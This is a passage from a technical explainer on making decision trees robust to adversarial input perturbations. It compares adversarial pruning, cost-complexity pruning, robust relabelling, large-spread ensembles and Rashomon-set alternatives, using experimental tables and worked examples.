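Despite the lack of a guarantee, the first results with pruned trees were encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained trees of depth 5 on nine two-class datasets, with r = 0.3. For each tree, they picked 100 test points that it classified correctly and computed the exact distance from each to the nearest input with a different prediction. They divided the average distance by the same average for an ordinary tree, so a ratio above 1 means the defence helped.

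Pruning was compared with robust splitting, a method from Chen and colleagues that assumes the attacker will move points near a threshold in the worst possible way. Robust splitting also used a radius of 0.3.

| Dataset | Training points deleted | Regular accuracy, ordinary tree | Regular accuracy, pruned data | Distance ratio, pruning | Distance ratio, robust splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
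| Australian credit | 7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 2.37 | 5.86 |
| Breast cancer | 2% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Covtype | 29% | 71.5% | 68.0% | 4.51 | 2.73 |
| Diabetes | 33% | 71.5% | 67.0% | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| F-mnist-06 (T-shirts, shirts) | 39% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| F-mnist-35 (dresses, sandals) | 13% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| Fourclass | 32% | 90.0% | 68.0% | 3.04 | 1.23 |
| Half-moons | 43% | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.58 | 1.98 |
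| Mnist-17 (digits 1 and 7) | 14% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 1.32 | 3.97 |

Pruning increased the average distance on all nine datasets and beat robust splitting on six. Where it lost, it tended to lose by a lot, with a ratio of 1.32 against 3.97 on Mnist-17, for example. The ratio averages 2.43 for pruning and 2.64 for robust splitting across the nine datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that pruning does slightly better overall, but they also count random forests, where pruning won on seven datasets. The forest distances come from an approximate attack, so they may be too large.

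Pruning lowered the trees' regular accuracy from 87.1% to 79.6% on average, and by 28 percentage points on Half-moons. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same pruned Half-moons data still had an accuracy of 84%, so much of the tree's loss there must come from how it uses the remaining points. The regular accuracy of the robustly split trees is not in the tables, so it is unclear whether theirs fell as much.

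The results also depend heavily on the radius. At r = 0.1, the average distance changed by less than 5% on six of the nine datasets. On Fourclass, pruning deleted 103 of the 662 training points and increased the distance by less than 1%. But on Australian credit, deleting six of 490 points nearly tripled the distance, while deleting 32 points at r = 0.3 had a smaller effect. One would expect this erratic pattern if pruning helps mainly by changing which split happens to be chosen. At r = 0.5, most of the valid ratios were higher still, but three datasets gave no valid result.

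### Pruning at small radii

The second experiment found almost no benefit from pruning. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer tested it on the ten datasets used earlier to measure how much accuracy ordinary trees lose, with attack radii between 0.005 and 0.1. The trees again had a depth of 5, but the measure was adversarial accuracy over all test points.

| Dataset | ε | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary tree | Adversarial accuracy, pruned data | Majority share |
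|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-authentication | 0.05 | 73.4% | 71.8% | 56% |
| Breast-cancer | 0.1 | 87.4% | 86.7% | 65% |
| Breast-cancer-diagnostic | 0.05 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 63% |
| Connectionist-bench-sonar | 0.05 | 48.2% | 48.2% | 53% |
| Ionosphere | 0.05 | 68.9% | 68.9% | 64% |
| Parkinsons | 0.05 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 65% |
| Qsar-biodegradation | 0.05 | 29.2% | 26.2% | 66% |
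| Spectf-heart | 0.005 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 73% |
| Wine | 0.025 | 52.6% | 56.2% | 63% |
| Mean | | 62.8% | 62.6% | 64.3% |

On average, the pruned trees score 62.6%, the ordinary trees 62.8%, and always predicting the majority class 64.3%. Pruning did not change the score on six datasets, made it slightly worse on three, and improved it on Wine. Only the change on Wine was larger than the reported spread between test rounds.

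The ensembles' scores hardly changed either. The mean rose from 61.2% to 62.0% for random forests and from 55.7% to 56.8% for gradient boosting. Six datasets had the same single-tree scores with and without pruning. On five of them, the forest and boosting scores were also unchanged, so pruning almost certainly deleted nothing there. On the sixth, Breast-cancer-diagnostic, the ensemble scores changed a little, which suggests that pruning removed a few points.

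Vos and Verwer give two reasons for these results. Pruning removes few points on many datasets, which explains why the pruned trees resemble ordinary ones. CART can also still choose non-robust splits on the remaining points, which explains why the trees are fragile even though the classes are well separated.

The Parkinsons dataset looks like a real case of the five-point example. It has 195 voice recordings with 22 features each. If pruning deleted nothing, no two training recordings with different labels are within 0.10 of each other, and some classifier could get all of them right under attack. The ordinary trees classify 87.2% of unaltered test recordings correctly and 51.3% under attack. Some of this loss would remain even with better splits, because new recordings can lie closer to the other class than any training recording does. But pruning also did nothing to make CART choose splits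 that classify the training recordings robustly.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the radius. Yang and colleagues pruned at 0.3, which is between 3 and 60 times the radii in the second experiment. Both experiments also tested the same breast cancer data at a radius of 0.1, and neither showed any benefit from pruning there. In the first, pruning deleted no points, and in the second, the score fell by less than one percentage point.

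Diabetes, which is also in both experiments, shows the effect over a wider range:

- At r = 0.01, the closest patients with different labels are too far apart for pruning to delete anyone, and adversarial accuracy stays at 70.8%.
- At r = 0.1, pruning deletes 33 of 568 training points and the average distance does not change.
- At r = 0.3, it deletes 189 points and the average distance more than doubles.

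The last result is less impressive than it sounds. About 35% of the patients belong to the smaller class, which would be roughly 199 of the 568 in the training set. Pruning would never delete more than that, and here it deleted 189, so the remaining data probably consist almost entirely of the larger class. A tree trained on them predicts that class nearly everywhere, and its regular accuracy of 67.0% is close to the majority share of 65%.

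A tree that predicts the same class for almost every input scores well on average distance, because an attacker has to move most points a long way to change the prediction. If the tree has no splits, no distance is enough. Yang and colleagues excluded classifiers that predicted only one label, but not those that predicted the same label almost every time. Vos and Verwer list the share of the majority class for every dataset, which makes such trees easier to spot.

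The average distance to the nearest wrong prediction can also rise without making an attack at a given radius any harder. Suppose every point starts at a distance of 0.06, and after pruning half of them are at 0.01 and the other half at 0.41. The average has risen by a factor of 3.5, from 0.06 to 0.21. But an attacker with ε = 0.05 could not fool the original tree on any of these points and can fool the new tree on half of them.

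The choice of test points also affects measured robustness. Yang and colleagues measured distance only for points that each tree classified correctly, so the pruned tree's errors did not count against its robustness. Suppose pruning deletes c from the five-point example and CART happens to choose x₁ ≤ 0.5. The new tree misclassifies c even without an attacker, so c drops out of the average. The other four points are 0.30 from the threshold on average, compared with 0.056 for all five points in the original tree, which gives a ratio above 5.

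That mistake lowers adversarial accuracy. On Half-moons, the pruned tree has a regular accuracy of 67%, so its adversarial accuracy cannot exceed 67% at any radius. The ordinary tree's regular accuracy is 95%, so it must have the higher adversarial accuracy when ε is small enough, though the pruned tree may do better when ε is large. The average distances do not show the ε at which the two accuracies cross.

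Neither experiment gives the adversarial accuracy, over all test points, for a tree that is grown on data pruned at a large radius and then attacked at a small one. That combination could do better than the second experiment suggests, since a larger pruning radius sometimes removes the points that spoil a robust split. Gerlach and colleagues tune the training radius separately from the attack radius for the robust methods they compare, but they do not include adversarial pruning. Vos repeats the small-radius results in his 2025 dissertation without trying other pruning radii.

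## How are non-robust splits removed from a finished tree?

CART can choose non-robust splits even when the training data are well separated. One remedy is to remove them after the tree is grown, using either cost-complexity pruning, which ignores attackers, or robust relabelling, which accounts for them.

### Cost-complexity pruning

A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure makes no mistakes on its training data, but its last splits often separate a few points that differ only by chance. Minimising training error always leads to a fully grown tree like this, as the textbook chapter *Binary recursive partitioning with CART* explains, so CART charges a price for every leaf. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a page from the documentation of a widely used Python library, the cost of a tree T is

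$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\widetilde{T}|$$

Here R(T) is the share of training points that the tree misclassifies, |T̃| is its number of leaves, and α is the penalty per leaf. A larger α gives a smaller tree. The user sets α, usually by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data.

To decide what to cut, the algorithm looks at the branch below each split t and works out how much error it prevents per extra leaf:

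$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|\widetilde{T}_t| - 1}$$

R(t) is the error if the whole branch became one leaf, R(T_t) is the error with the branch in place, and |T̃_t| is the number of leaves in the branch. The algorithm finds the branch with the lowest value, replaces it with a leaf, and recalculates. It stops when every remaining branch reduces the error by more than α per leaf.

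This can accidentally help against an attacker. Suppose a dataset has one feature, with class 0 points at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and class 1 points at 0.25, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The point at 0.25 is probably noise. CART first splits at 0.55, then at 0.225 and 0.275 to give that point its own leaf. With ε = 0.05, the attacker can push the points at 0.20 and 0.30 into that leaf and the point at 0.25 out of it, so the tree's adversarial accuracy is 5/8 (62.5%).

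The two extra splits prevent one error among the eight points and add two leaves, so their branch reduces the error rate by 0.0625 per added leaf. Once that branch is removed, the split at 0.55 reduces it by 0.375 per added leaf. For any α between these values, pruning leaves only the split at 0.55. The new tree misclassifies the noisy point, but the attacker cannot change its predictions on the other seven, so adversarial accuracy rises to 87.5%.

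On the five points a to e, cost-complexity pruning favors the fragile tree instead of the robust one. The fragile split x₂ ≤ 0.5 reduces the error from 40% to 0 with one extra leaf, a reduction of 0.4 per extra leaf. The fully robust tree, which splits on x₁ ≤ 0.5 and then on x₂ ≤ 0.41, also reduces the error to 0 but needs two extra leaves, so its reduction is only 0.2 per extra leaf. If α is 0.3, pruning keeps the fragile tree intact and cuts the robust tree down to a single leaf. Scikit-learn uses Gini impurity instead of the error rate for R, which changes the two values to 0.48 and 0.24 but not their order.

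Choosing α by adversarial accuracy would help only a little. It would change how much of the tree is pruned, but the order in which branches are removed would still depend on how many unaltered points they classify correctly.

### Robust relabelling

Robust relabelling treats the splits as fixed and asks which prediction each leaf should make. The attacker's radius ε matters only because it determines which leaves each point can reach. For two classes, the procedure in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* is as follows:

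1. Find the reachable leaves of every training point.
2. Draw a graph that links two points if they have different labels and can reach the same leaf.
3. Find a minimum vertex cover of this graph, by the same matching method as in adversarial pruning, and set those points aside.
4. Give each leaf the class of the remaining points that can reach it.
5. Wherever both leaves below a split now make the same prediction, replace the split with one leaf. Repeat this further up the tree.

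The fourth step never gives a leaf conflicting labels, because if remaining points from both classes could reach the same leaf, the graph would still have a link between them. If no remaining point can reach a leaf, its label doesn't affect how many training points the tree classifies correctly under attack.

In the eight-point example, the noisy point can reach the three leaves to the left of 0.55. The four class 0 points can reach only those leaves, so each is linked to the noisy point. There are no other links because the three class 1 points on the right cannot cross 0.55. The minimum cover is therefore the noisy point alone. Setting it aside changes the narrow leaf's label to class 0, so the splits at 0.225 and 0.275 are removed. The result is the same tree that cost-complexity pruning produced.

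Vos and Verwer show similar effects on three artificial two-dimensional datasets in which 5% of the labels are wrong. The ordinary trees contain thin slivers of one class inside regions of the other, and relabelling removes them.

### Relabelling the five-point tree

The tree with the split x₂ ≤ 0.5 has a lower leaf for class 0 and an upper leaf for class 1. With ε = 0.1, the points can reach these leaves:

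| Point | Class | Range of x₂ under attack | Reachable leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.38–0.58 | both |
| b | 0 | 0.38–0.58 | both |
| c | 0 | 0.20–0.40 | lower |
| d | 1 | 0.42–0.62 | both |
| e | 1 | 0.42–0.62 | both |

Both points of class 1 share a leaf with all three points of class 0, so the graph has six links. The smallest set of points that touches every link is {d, e}. Of the remaining points, a and b can reach both leaves, so both leaves must predict class 0. The split then has no effect, and merging the leaves removes it.

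The pruned tree always predicts class 0. Pruning raises adversarial accuracy from 20% to 60% and lowers regular accuracy from 100% to 60%. Two leaves can be labelled in only four ways, and the other three score lower under attack. Predicting class 1 everywhere scores 40%, the original labels score 20%, and swapping them scores 0%.

Adversarial pruning found no links among these points because points with different labels are far enough apart. Points a and e, for example, are 0.8 apart on x₁, but this tree never tests x₁, so the distance does not protect them.

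### Why the result is optimal

If a labelling classifies a training point correctly under attack, every leaf the point can reach must predict its class. Two such points with different classes cannot share a reachable leaf, so no two such points are linked. Every link must then include at least one point on which the labelling fails under attack, which means the failed points form a vertex cover. Any labelling therefore fails on at least as many points as the minimum cover C contains.

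Relabelling reaches this limit. After C has been set aside, each leaf takes the class of every remaining point that can reach it, so all the remaining points are correct wherever the attacker moves them. With n training points and a maximum matching M, Kőnig's theorem gives |C| = |M|, and the best adversarial accuracy on the training data is

$$1 - \frac{|M|}{n}$$

In the five-point tree, one maximum matching pairs a with d and b with e, so the best score is 1 − 2/5, or 60%.

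The formula has the same form as the limit for every classifier, but it uses a different graph. If the attacker can move two points to the same place, the attacker can also move them to the same leaf, so the relabelling graph contains every link in the other graph and usually many more. For these five points, the limit for every classifier is 100%. The limit for relabelling is 40 percentage points lower because the tree keeps the split x₂ ≤ 0.5.

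The options for relabelling include the original labels and both constant predictions, so relabelling can never do worse than any of them on the training data, though it may on test data. The proof uses only the list of leaves that each point can reach, so it holds whatever the shape of the attack. Relabelling could therefore handle a fraudster who can change some fields freely and others not at all.

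When the radius ε is 0, each point can reach only its own leaf, so the minimum cover consists of the minority-class points in each leaf. Relabelling then gives every leaf its majority class, as CART does, apart from ties. When ε is so large that every point can reach every leaf, the cover is the smaller class in the whole dataset, and the tree predicts the same class everywhere.

### Ties and a missing step in the pseudocode

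There can be several minimum covers, and they may lead to trees with very different regular accuracy. In the earlier one-feature example, class 0 has points at 0.10 and 0.45, class 1 has points at 0.50, 0.54 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.475, and ε = 0.05. The points at 0.45 and 0.50 can reach both leaves, and each of the others can reach only its own. This gives four links, which two points can cover.

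One minimum cover is {0.45, 0.50}. Setting these points aside leaves the tree unchanged, with 100% regular accuracy and 60% adversarial accuracy. The other is {0.10, 0.45}, which leaves only class 1 and produces a constant prediction with 60% accuracy on both measures. Relabelling maximises only adversarial accuracy, so it does not favour the first tree, even though that tree is more useful. The choice of cover here depends on an arbitrary detail of the matching method. A search that starts from unpaired class 0 points returns {0.10, 0.45}, and one that starts from unpaired class 1 points returns {0.45, 0.50}.

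The paper's pseudocode also computes the cover but fails to remove it before labeling the leaves. It labels a leaf 0 if any class 0 training point can reach it, even one in the cover, and 1 otherwise. In the one-feature example, the point at 0.45 can reach the right leaf, so this rule would label both leaves 0. Adversarial accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%, which contradicts the theorem. The paper's text and proof both remove the cover first, and that is the version to follow. Vos's dissertation reprints the pseudocode with the same omission.

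The experiments probably used the correct version of the rule. On Diabetes, most leaves of a depth-5 tree are likely to be within reach of at least one class 0 patient, so under the printed rule nearly all the leaves would predict class 0. Regular accuracy would then be near 65% or 35%, depending on which class is coded as 0, but the relabelled trees reached 73.8%.

### Running time

A tree with 32 leaves has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible labellings, so trying them all is out of the question for most purposes. With n training points, m features and |T_L| leaves, relabelling takes time at most proportional to

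$$nm|T_L| + n^2|T_L| + n^{2.5}$$

The first term is for finding the reachable leaves, the second for comparing the leaves of every pair of points, and the third for the matching. The graph tends to be denser than the one for adversarial pruning, because two points in the same leaf are linked whenever their labels differ, however far apart they are. If 1,000 points of each class can reach the same leaf, that leaf produces a million links.

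Even so, Vos and Verwer relabelled single trees within seconds on a laptop, using up to all 6,497 wines in the Wine dataset. Ensembles took much longer; the random forest for Wine had 86,474 leaves, compared with 31 for the single tree.

### What relabelling did to ordinary trees

The main test used the same ten datasets, attack radii and depth-5 trees as the small-radius experiment with adversarial pruning. The trees were relabelled on their training data and scored on test data.

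| Dataset | Adversarial accuracy, before | Adversarial accuracy, after | Regular accuracy, before | Regular accuracy, after | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-authentication | 73.4% | 82.3% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 56% |
| Breast-cancer | 87.4% | 90.3% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 65% |
| Breast-cancer-diagnostic | 61.7% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 63% |
| Connectionist-bench-sonar | 48.2% | 57.3% | 74.0% | 71.6% | 53% |
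| Ionosphere | 68.9% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 85.7% | 64% |
| Parkinsons | 51.3% | 75.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 70.8% | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 65% |
| Qsar-biodegradation | 29.2% | 66.1% | 81.9% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Spectf-heart | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 73% |
| Wine | 52.6% | 61.0% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 63% |
| Mean | 62.8% | 74.8% | 84.5% | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Mean adversarial accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, while regular accuracy fell by about 3 points. With adversarial pruning, mean adversarial accuracy was 62.6%. Relabelling beat pruning on nine of the ten datasets and tied on Spectf-heart, where neither method changed the score.

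Qsar-biodegradation accounts for nearly a third of the total gain and more than half of the total loss. Its relabelled trees have the same accuracy with and without an attacker, and that accuracy equals the majority class's share of the data, so the trees almost certainly predict one class for every chemical, as in the five-point example. Relabelling is optimal for the training data, so CART's splits must have been useless there against an attacker with ε = 0.05, in the sense that no labelling of the leaves did better than always predicting the same class.

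The other nine datasets better show the usual trade-off, with adversarial accuracy rising by 9 points on average and regular accuracy falling by 1.4. On Breast-cancer-diagnostic, for instance, relabelling raised adversarial accuracy by 19 points and lowered regular accuracy by less than 2. A few bad leaves seem to have caused much of the vulnerability to attack, as in the eight-point example.

A tree's accuracy under attack can rise a lot and still be little better than always predicting the majority class. On Parkinsons it rose by almost 25 points but ended less than a point above the majority share, and on Wine it stayed 2 points below. Relabelling could have produced a constant prediction on Wine too, so the relabelled trees must have at least matched the majority share on the training data and then done worse on new wines.

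Vos and Verwer also relabelled ordinary ensembles of 100 trees, although the proof covers only single trees. Mean adversarial accuracy rose from 61.2% to about 76% for random forests and from 55.7% to 75.0% for gradient boosting. The ensembles lost more regular accuracy than single trees did. The mean fell from 88.8% to 81.4% for forests and from 86.3% to 80.5% for boosting, with the largest losses on Qsar-biodegradation and Wine. The Wine figures are rough because Vos and Verwer used only 100 test wines to save time.

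### The two kinds of tree pruning on Diabetes

Relabelling and cost-complexity pruning both simplify a tree, so Vos and Verwer compared them on the Diabetes dataset. They grew trees without a size limit so that both methods had plenty to remove. They varied the penalty per leaf, α, from 0 to around 0.04 and the relabelling radius from 0 to around 0.15, and measured test accuracy with and without an attacker. The attacker's radius stayed at 0.01.

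Both methods improved on the unpruned tree in regular and adversarial accuracy. A fully grown tree memorises noise, and the leaves that fit this noise give worse predictions for new patients whether or not anyone alters the data. As expected from their objectives, cost-complexity pruning gave the better regular accuracy and relabelling the better adversarial accuracy. The same general pattern appeared on other datasets, though the size of the effects varied.

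The comparison also helps explain why relabelling barely changed the Diabetes score in the main test. A depth limit of 5 had already prevented most of the small leaves that relabelling would remove. The ordinary depth-5 trees lost only about 3 points to the attacker, so there was little for relabelling to recover.

### Pruning as one step in building an ensemble

Two other methods prune trees or ensembles with an attacker in mind, but both combine pruning with other changes. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* prunes a random forest by removing whole trees instead of splits, which produces a "large-spread" ensemble that is easy to check. Thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart, so an attacker who can move a feature by up to ε can cross its thresholds in at most one tree. Successful attacks on different trees must therefore use different features,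 and the attacker can carry them all out at once. For the ℓ∞ attacker and a majority vote, a correct prediction is then safe unless the attacker can fool more than half of the trees individually, which is easy to check one tree at a time.

Selecting trees was not enough for this. In the ordinary forests the researchers trained, any two trees broke the rule, apparently because trees tend to reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm therefore also moves thresholds. It trains more trees than it needs and starts from a random one. It then repeatedly takes the tree that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest features and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, it discards that tree.

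The large-spread rule considers only the distance between thresholds, so a surviving split can still be non-robust if its threshold lies close to the data. The resulting ensembles were still more robust than ordinary ones on four public datasets, though they lost some regular accuracy. One likely reason for the added robustness is that altering a single feature can no longer mislead many trees at once.

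In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) prune each new tree during gradient boosting. Their algorithm already accounts for an attacker when choosing splits, but it evaluates each split only within its own branch. An attacker can push a point near a threshold higher in the tree into any of several branches, so a split that helps the point in one branch may achieve nothing if the attacker can send it to another.

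Suppose an attacker can move a point to either side of the top split, and its loss (a numerical penalty for a bad prediction) is 3 on both sides. A further split on the left reduces the point's loss there to 0 but raises the total loss of the other points by 2. Within the left branch, this lowers the loss by 1. But the attacker can send the point to the right, where its loss is still 3, so the total worst-case loss rises by 2.

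To catch such splits, the algorithm goes back over the finished tree from the leaves upwards and prunes according to the loss of the whole ensemble. Calculating the exact worst case would be too slow, so it uses an upper bound. For a point x with label y, coded as −1 or 1, and an ensemble of trees f₁ to f_T, the bound is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\Big(y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x+\delta)\Big) \;\le\; L\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta)\Big)$$

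L is a loss that falls as the prediction becomes more clearly correct, and δ is the attacker's change. The right-hand side lets the attacker choose a different δ for each tree, but a real attacker must use the same δ for all of them, so the true loss cannot exceed the right-hand side. Each minimum can be found by checking only the leaves that x can reach in one tree.

Pruning guarantees that every new tree lowers this bound on the training data, because even in the worst case it leaves the top split, and a single split chosen this way always lowers the bound. Andriushchenko and Hein report that pruning a tree down to one split is very rarely necessary.

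## Why can removing splits not replace choosing better ones?

Cost-complexity pruning and robust relabelling both start from a finished tree, whose splits divide the feature space into boxes, one per leaf. Relabelling can change the class of each box, and pruning a branch gives all its boxes the same class, but neither method can add a split or move a threshold. The boundary between classes can therefore run only along thresholds already in the tree, even if a different threshold or an unused feature would have been better.

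Relabelling a tree's leaves can do everything that pruning can, because any pruned tree makes the same predictions as the full tree with suitable leaf labels. So the highest adversarial accuracy that relabelling can reach on the training data is also an upper limit for pruning.

Most alternative splits are no longer available when pruning starts. In the experiments on Qsar-biodegradation, each tree was trained on 844 chemicals with 41 features. This allows up to 34,563 candidates for the first split (fewer if values repeat), but a tree of depth 5 keeps at most 31 splits.

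Vos accepts this limit for speed: "we optimize only the model's predictions, not the model's question part." Optimizing the splits too would be far harder. In 2022, *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* called it infeasible beyond depth 2, even for datasets of a few hundred points.

### The best score the boxes allow

Suppose class 0 is the majority and every leaf predicts it. Adversarial accuracy then equals the majority share. Now switch some set of leaves S to class 1. The tree gains every class 1 point that the attacker cannot move out of S, and loses every class 0 point that the attacker can move into it. With n training points, the best relabelling therefore scores

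$$\text{majority share} + \max_S \frac{\text{stay}(S) - \text{enter}(S)}{n}$$

where stay(S) counts the class 1 points whose reachable leaves all lie in S, and enter(S) counts the class 0 points with at least one reachable leaf in S. The set S may be empty, so the result is never below the majority share. It equals the score from the matching formula, but this version makes it easier to see when a region survives: the minority points trapped inside must outnumber the majority points that can get in.

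The score also cannot exceed the limit for every classifier, which depends only on the data and ε. On the training data, then,

$$\text{majority share} \;\le\; \text{best relabelling} \;\le\; \text{limit for every classifier}$$

If the best relabelling falls short of the limit on the right, it is because the tree has too few splits or has them in the wrong places.

### The trees that CART passed over

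In the five-point example, CART's tree has one split, x₂ ≤ 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The upper leaf predicts class 1. The attacker can move both class 1 points out of it and a and b into it, so stay − enter is 0 − 2. Labelling only the lower leaf class 1, or both leaves, also gives a negative number, so the best choice is to leave S empty. This is why relabelling ended with a tree that always predicts class 0.

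| Tree | Regular accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Available by pruning or relabelling CART's tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 100% | 20% | yes, it is CART's tree |
| always class 0 | 60% | 60% | yes |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 80% | 80% | no |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5, then x₂ ≤ 0.41 on the right | 100% | 100% | no |

With a split at x₁ ≤ 0.5, points d and e cannot leave the right leaf, and c is the only class 0 point there. Stay − enter is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, which adds one of the five points to the majority share of 60%, for a total of 80%. A further split at x₂ ≤ 0.41 keeps c out of the leaf that holds d and e, which raises the total to 100%.

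CART passed over x₁ ≤ 0.5 because that split misclassifies c. If CART had been forced to start with it, it would have found the split on x₂ at 0.41 by itself, since only a split on x₂ separates the classes perfectly among c, d and e, and 0.41 is the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.52. The choice of the first split therefore made the difference between 100% and the 60% that relabelling can achieve.

Moving the threshold on x₂ would not have helped, because the pruned tree does not use the other feature. If a classifier uses only x₂, the attacker can make points a and d indistinguishable, and likewise b and e. The classifier must then fail on at least one point of each pair, so it cannot score above 60% with any number of thresholds.

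### Collapse to the majority class

The same failure seems to have occurred on a real dataset, Qsar-biodegradation, where relabelling left the depth-5 trees' accuracy at the majority class's share of the data. The relabelled forests and boosted ensembles ended there too, at 66.3% with and without an attacker, down from a regular accuracy of about 87%. The spread between test rounds shrank from more than 2 percentage points to 0.2 for the ensembles and from 4.2 to 0.4 for the single trees. A model that always predicts the same class would behave this way, since its score changes only with the mix of classes in the test set. The single trees' slightly lower score (66.1%) and wider spread suggest that one or two of them kept a small leaf for the minority class.

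Better splits were available for these chemicals. Vos and Verwer also grew trees with GROOT, their algorithm for robust training, and relabelled them the same way. At the same depth, those trees reached an adversarial accuracy of 73.6%. Both sets of trees had the best possible labels for their training data, so apart from some noise (the GROOT trees' scores had a spread of 5 points), the 7.5-point difference must come from the splits.

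On Parkinsons, too, the relabelled trees' accuracy under attack (75.9%) was barely above the majority class's share of the data (75%). Their regular accuracy was 85.1%, so they were not making constant predictions, but an attacker could cancel nearly all the benefit of what they had learned. The relabelled forests did come close to a constant prediction. Relabelling reduced their regular accuracy from 91.3% to 75.9%, and their accuracy under attack was 74.9%. The two models have almost the same adversarial accuracy, but the single tree is clearly more useful when nobody is attacking.

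Relabelling can also keep most of what a tree has learned. On Banknote-authentication, relabelled ordinary trees under attack were still 26 points more accurate than always predicting the majority class. Relabelled GROOT trees did only 0.1 points better, so choosing splits with the attacker in mind made almost no difference, possibly because these data have only four features and a tree of depth 5 probably tests all of them. On Ionosphere, which has 34 features, relabelled GROOT trees scored 88.9%, almost 10 points more than relabelled ordinary trees.

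### Equally accurate trees with other splits

In the five-point example, a learner can get better splits without giving up any regular accuracy, because the tree with two splits also classifies every unaltered point correctly. Real data often allow many trees of about the same quality. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every small tree in this set. TreeFARMS scores each tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf.

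Hsu and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on six datasets from areas such as lending and criminal justice, with trees limited to depth 5 and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. They kept every tree whose objective value was within 0.01 of the lowest on four of the datasets, and within 0.02 and 0.04 on the other two. The resulting sets averaged between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees, partly because Hsu and colleagues tuned the tolerance to make them large.

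The robust tree for the five points belongs to the Rashomon set under the stricter rule. CART's tree makes no errors and has two leaves, so its objective value is 0.02. The robust tree's value is 0.03 because it has one more leaf. The tree that relabelling produced has one leaf and an error rate of 40%, so its value is 0.41, far outside the set.

A theorem by Xin and colleagues also bears on adversarial pruning. If one deletes K of n training points and finds the lowest-cost tree for the rest, that tree's cost on the full data is at most 2K/n above the minimum. Deleting six of 490 points, for instance, can add at most about 0.024. Deleting a few points can therefore lead a learner to a different tree that is nearly as good and has splits that no pruning of the original tree could produce. However, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the lowest-cost tree, which CART does not guarantee.

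To test robustness, Hsu and colleagues altered the inputs within a radius of 0.1 to fool the best tree in each set, then gave the same altered inputs to the other trees. Many did much better on them than the best tree. In general, the more a tree's predictions differed from the best tree's on unaltered data, the better it withstood the attack, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. The link was weaker on the other two, Adult and Bank, where some trees made the same predictions as the best tree on unaltered data and still did well on the altered inputs. The robust five-point tree likewise makes the same predictions as CART's tree on unaltered data and still does well on altered inputs.

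This is good evidence that the alternatives exist, but weaker evidence that any of them is robust. The attacks were aimed at the best tree, and another tree may classify the altered points correctly only because it has different weaknesses. Suppose the five points had a third feature, x₃, with the same values as x₂. An attacker could fool the tree with x₂ ≤ 0.5 by changing only x₂. A tree with x₃ ≤ 0.5 would still classify all those altered points correctly, but an attack aimed at it would reduce its accuracy to 20% as well. This matters less for the defence that mainly interests Hsu and colleagues, in which an organisation switches to another tree once it notices an attack.

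One test attacked each tree separately, using trees up to depth 4 and three of the datasets, converted to yes-or-no features. The attacker could flip one feature per point, and accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one in the sets of nearly optimal trees. If that is the attack one expects, choosing among nearly optimal trees is not enough, and a robust tree would have to give up more accuracy on unattacked data. Many of the same trees might still hold up well against small shifts in continuous features.

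*The Rashomon Set Has It All*, a companion study with the same first author, examines trees individually. It finds that, across seven measures of trustworthiness, the Rashomon set almost always contains a tree that does at least as well as methods designed for that measure. This is more direct evidence than the attacks on the best tree about whether better splits exist with little loss of regular accuracy. However, the result is relative, so a tree that matches a specialised method can still be fragile if that method also does badly.

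### When the tree already contains the right splits

Pruning needs only enough good splits somewhere in the tree, and a large tree has many. Imagine 14 points at four positions, again with ε = 0.1:

| | x₁ = 0.2 | x₁ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.52 | 1 of class 0, 2 of class 1 | 4 of class 1 |
| x₂ = 0.48 | 4 of class 0 | 2 of class 0, 1 of class 1 |

CART chooses the fragile split x₂ ≤ 0.5 over the safe split x₁ ≤ 0.5 because its weighted impurity is lower (0.245 versus 0.408). It then splits both halves at x₁ ≤ 0.5, because this lowers the impurity a little further. Both leaves below the x₂ threshold predict class 0 and both leaves above it predict class 1, so the tree classifies 12 of the 14 unaltered points correctly. Under attack it classifies none correctly, because the attacker can move every point across the x₂ threshold.

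No point can cross the threshold on x₁, though, so relabelling gives class 0 to both leaves on the left and class 1 to both on the right. Adversarial accuracy rises from zero to 10 out of 14, or 71%, which is the most any classifier could achieve on these points. The split on x₂ is still at the top of the tree, but it no longer affects any prediction. Relabelling has in effect replaced it with a better split that CART had already made lower in the tree.

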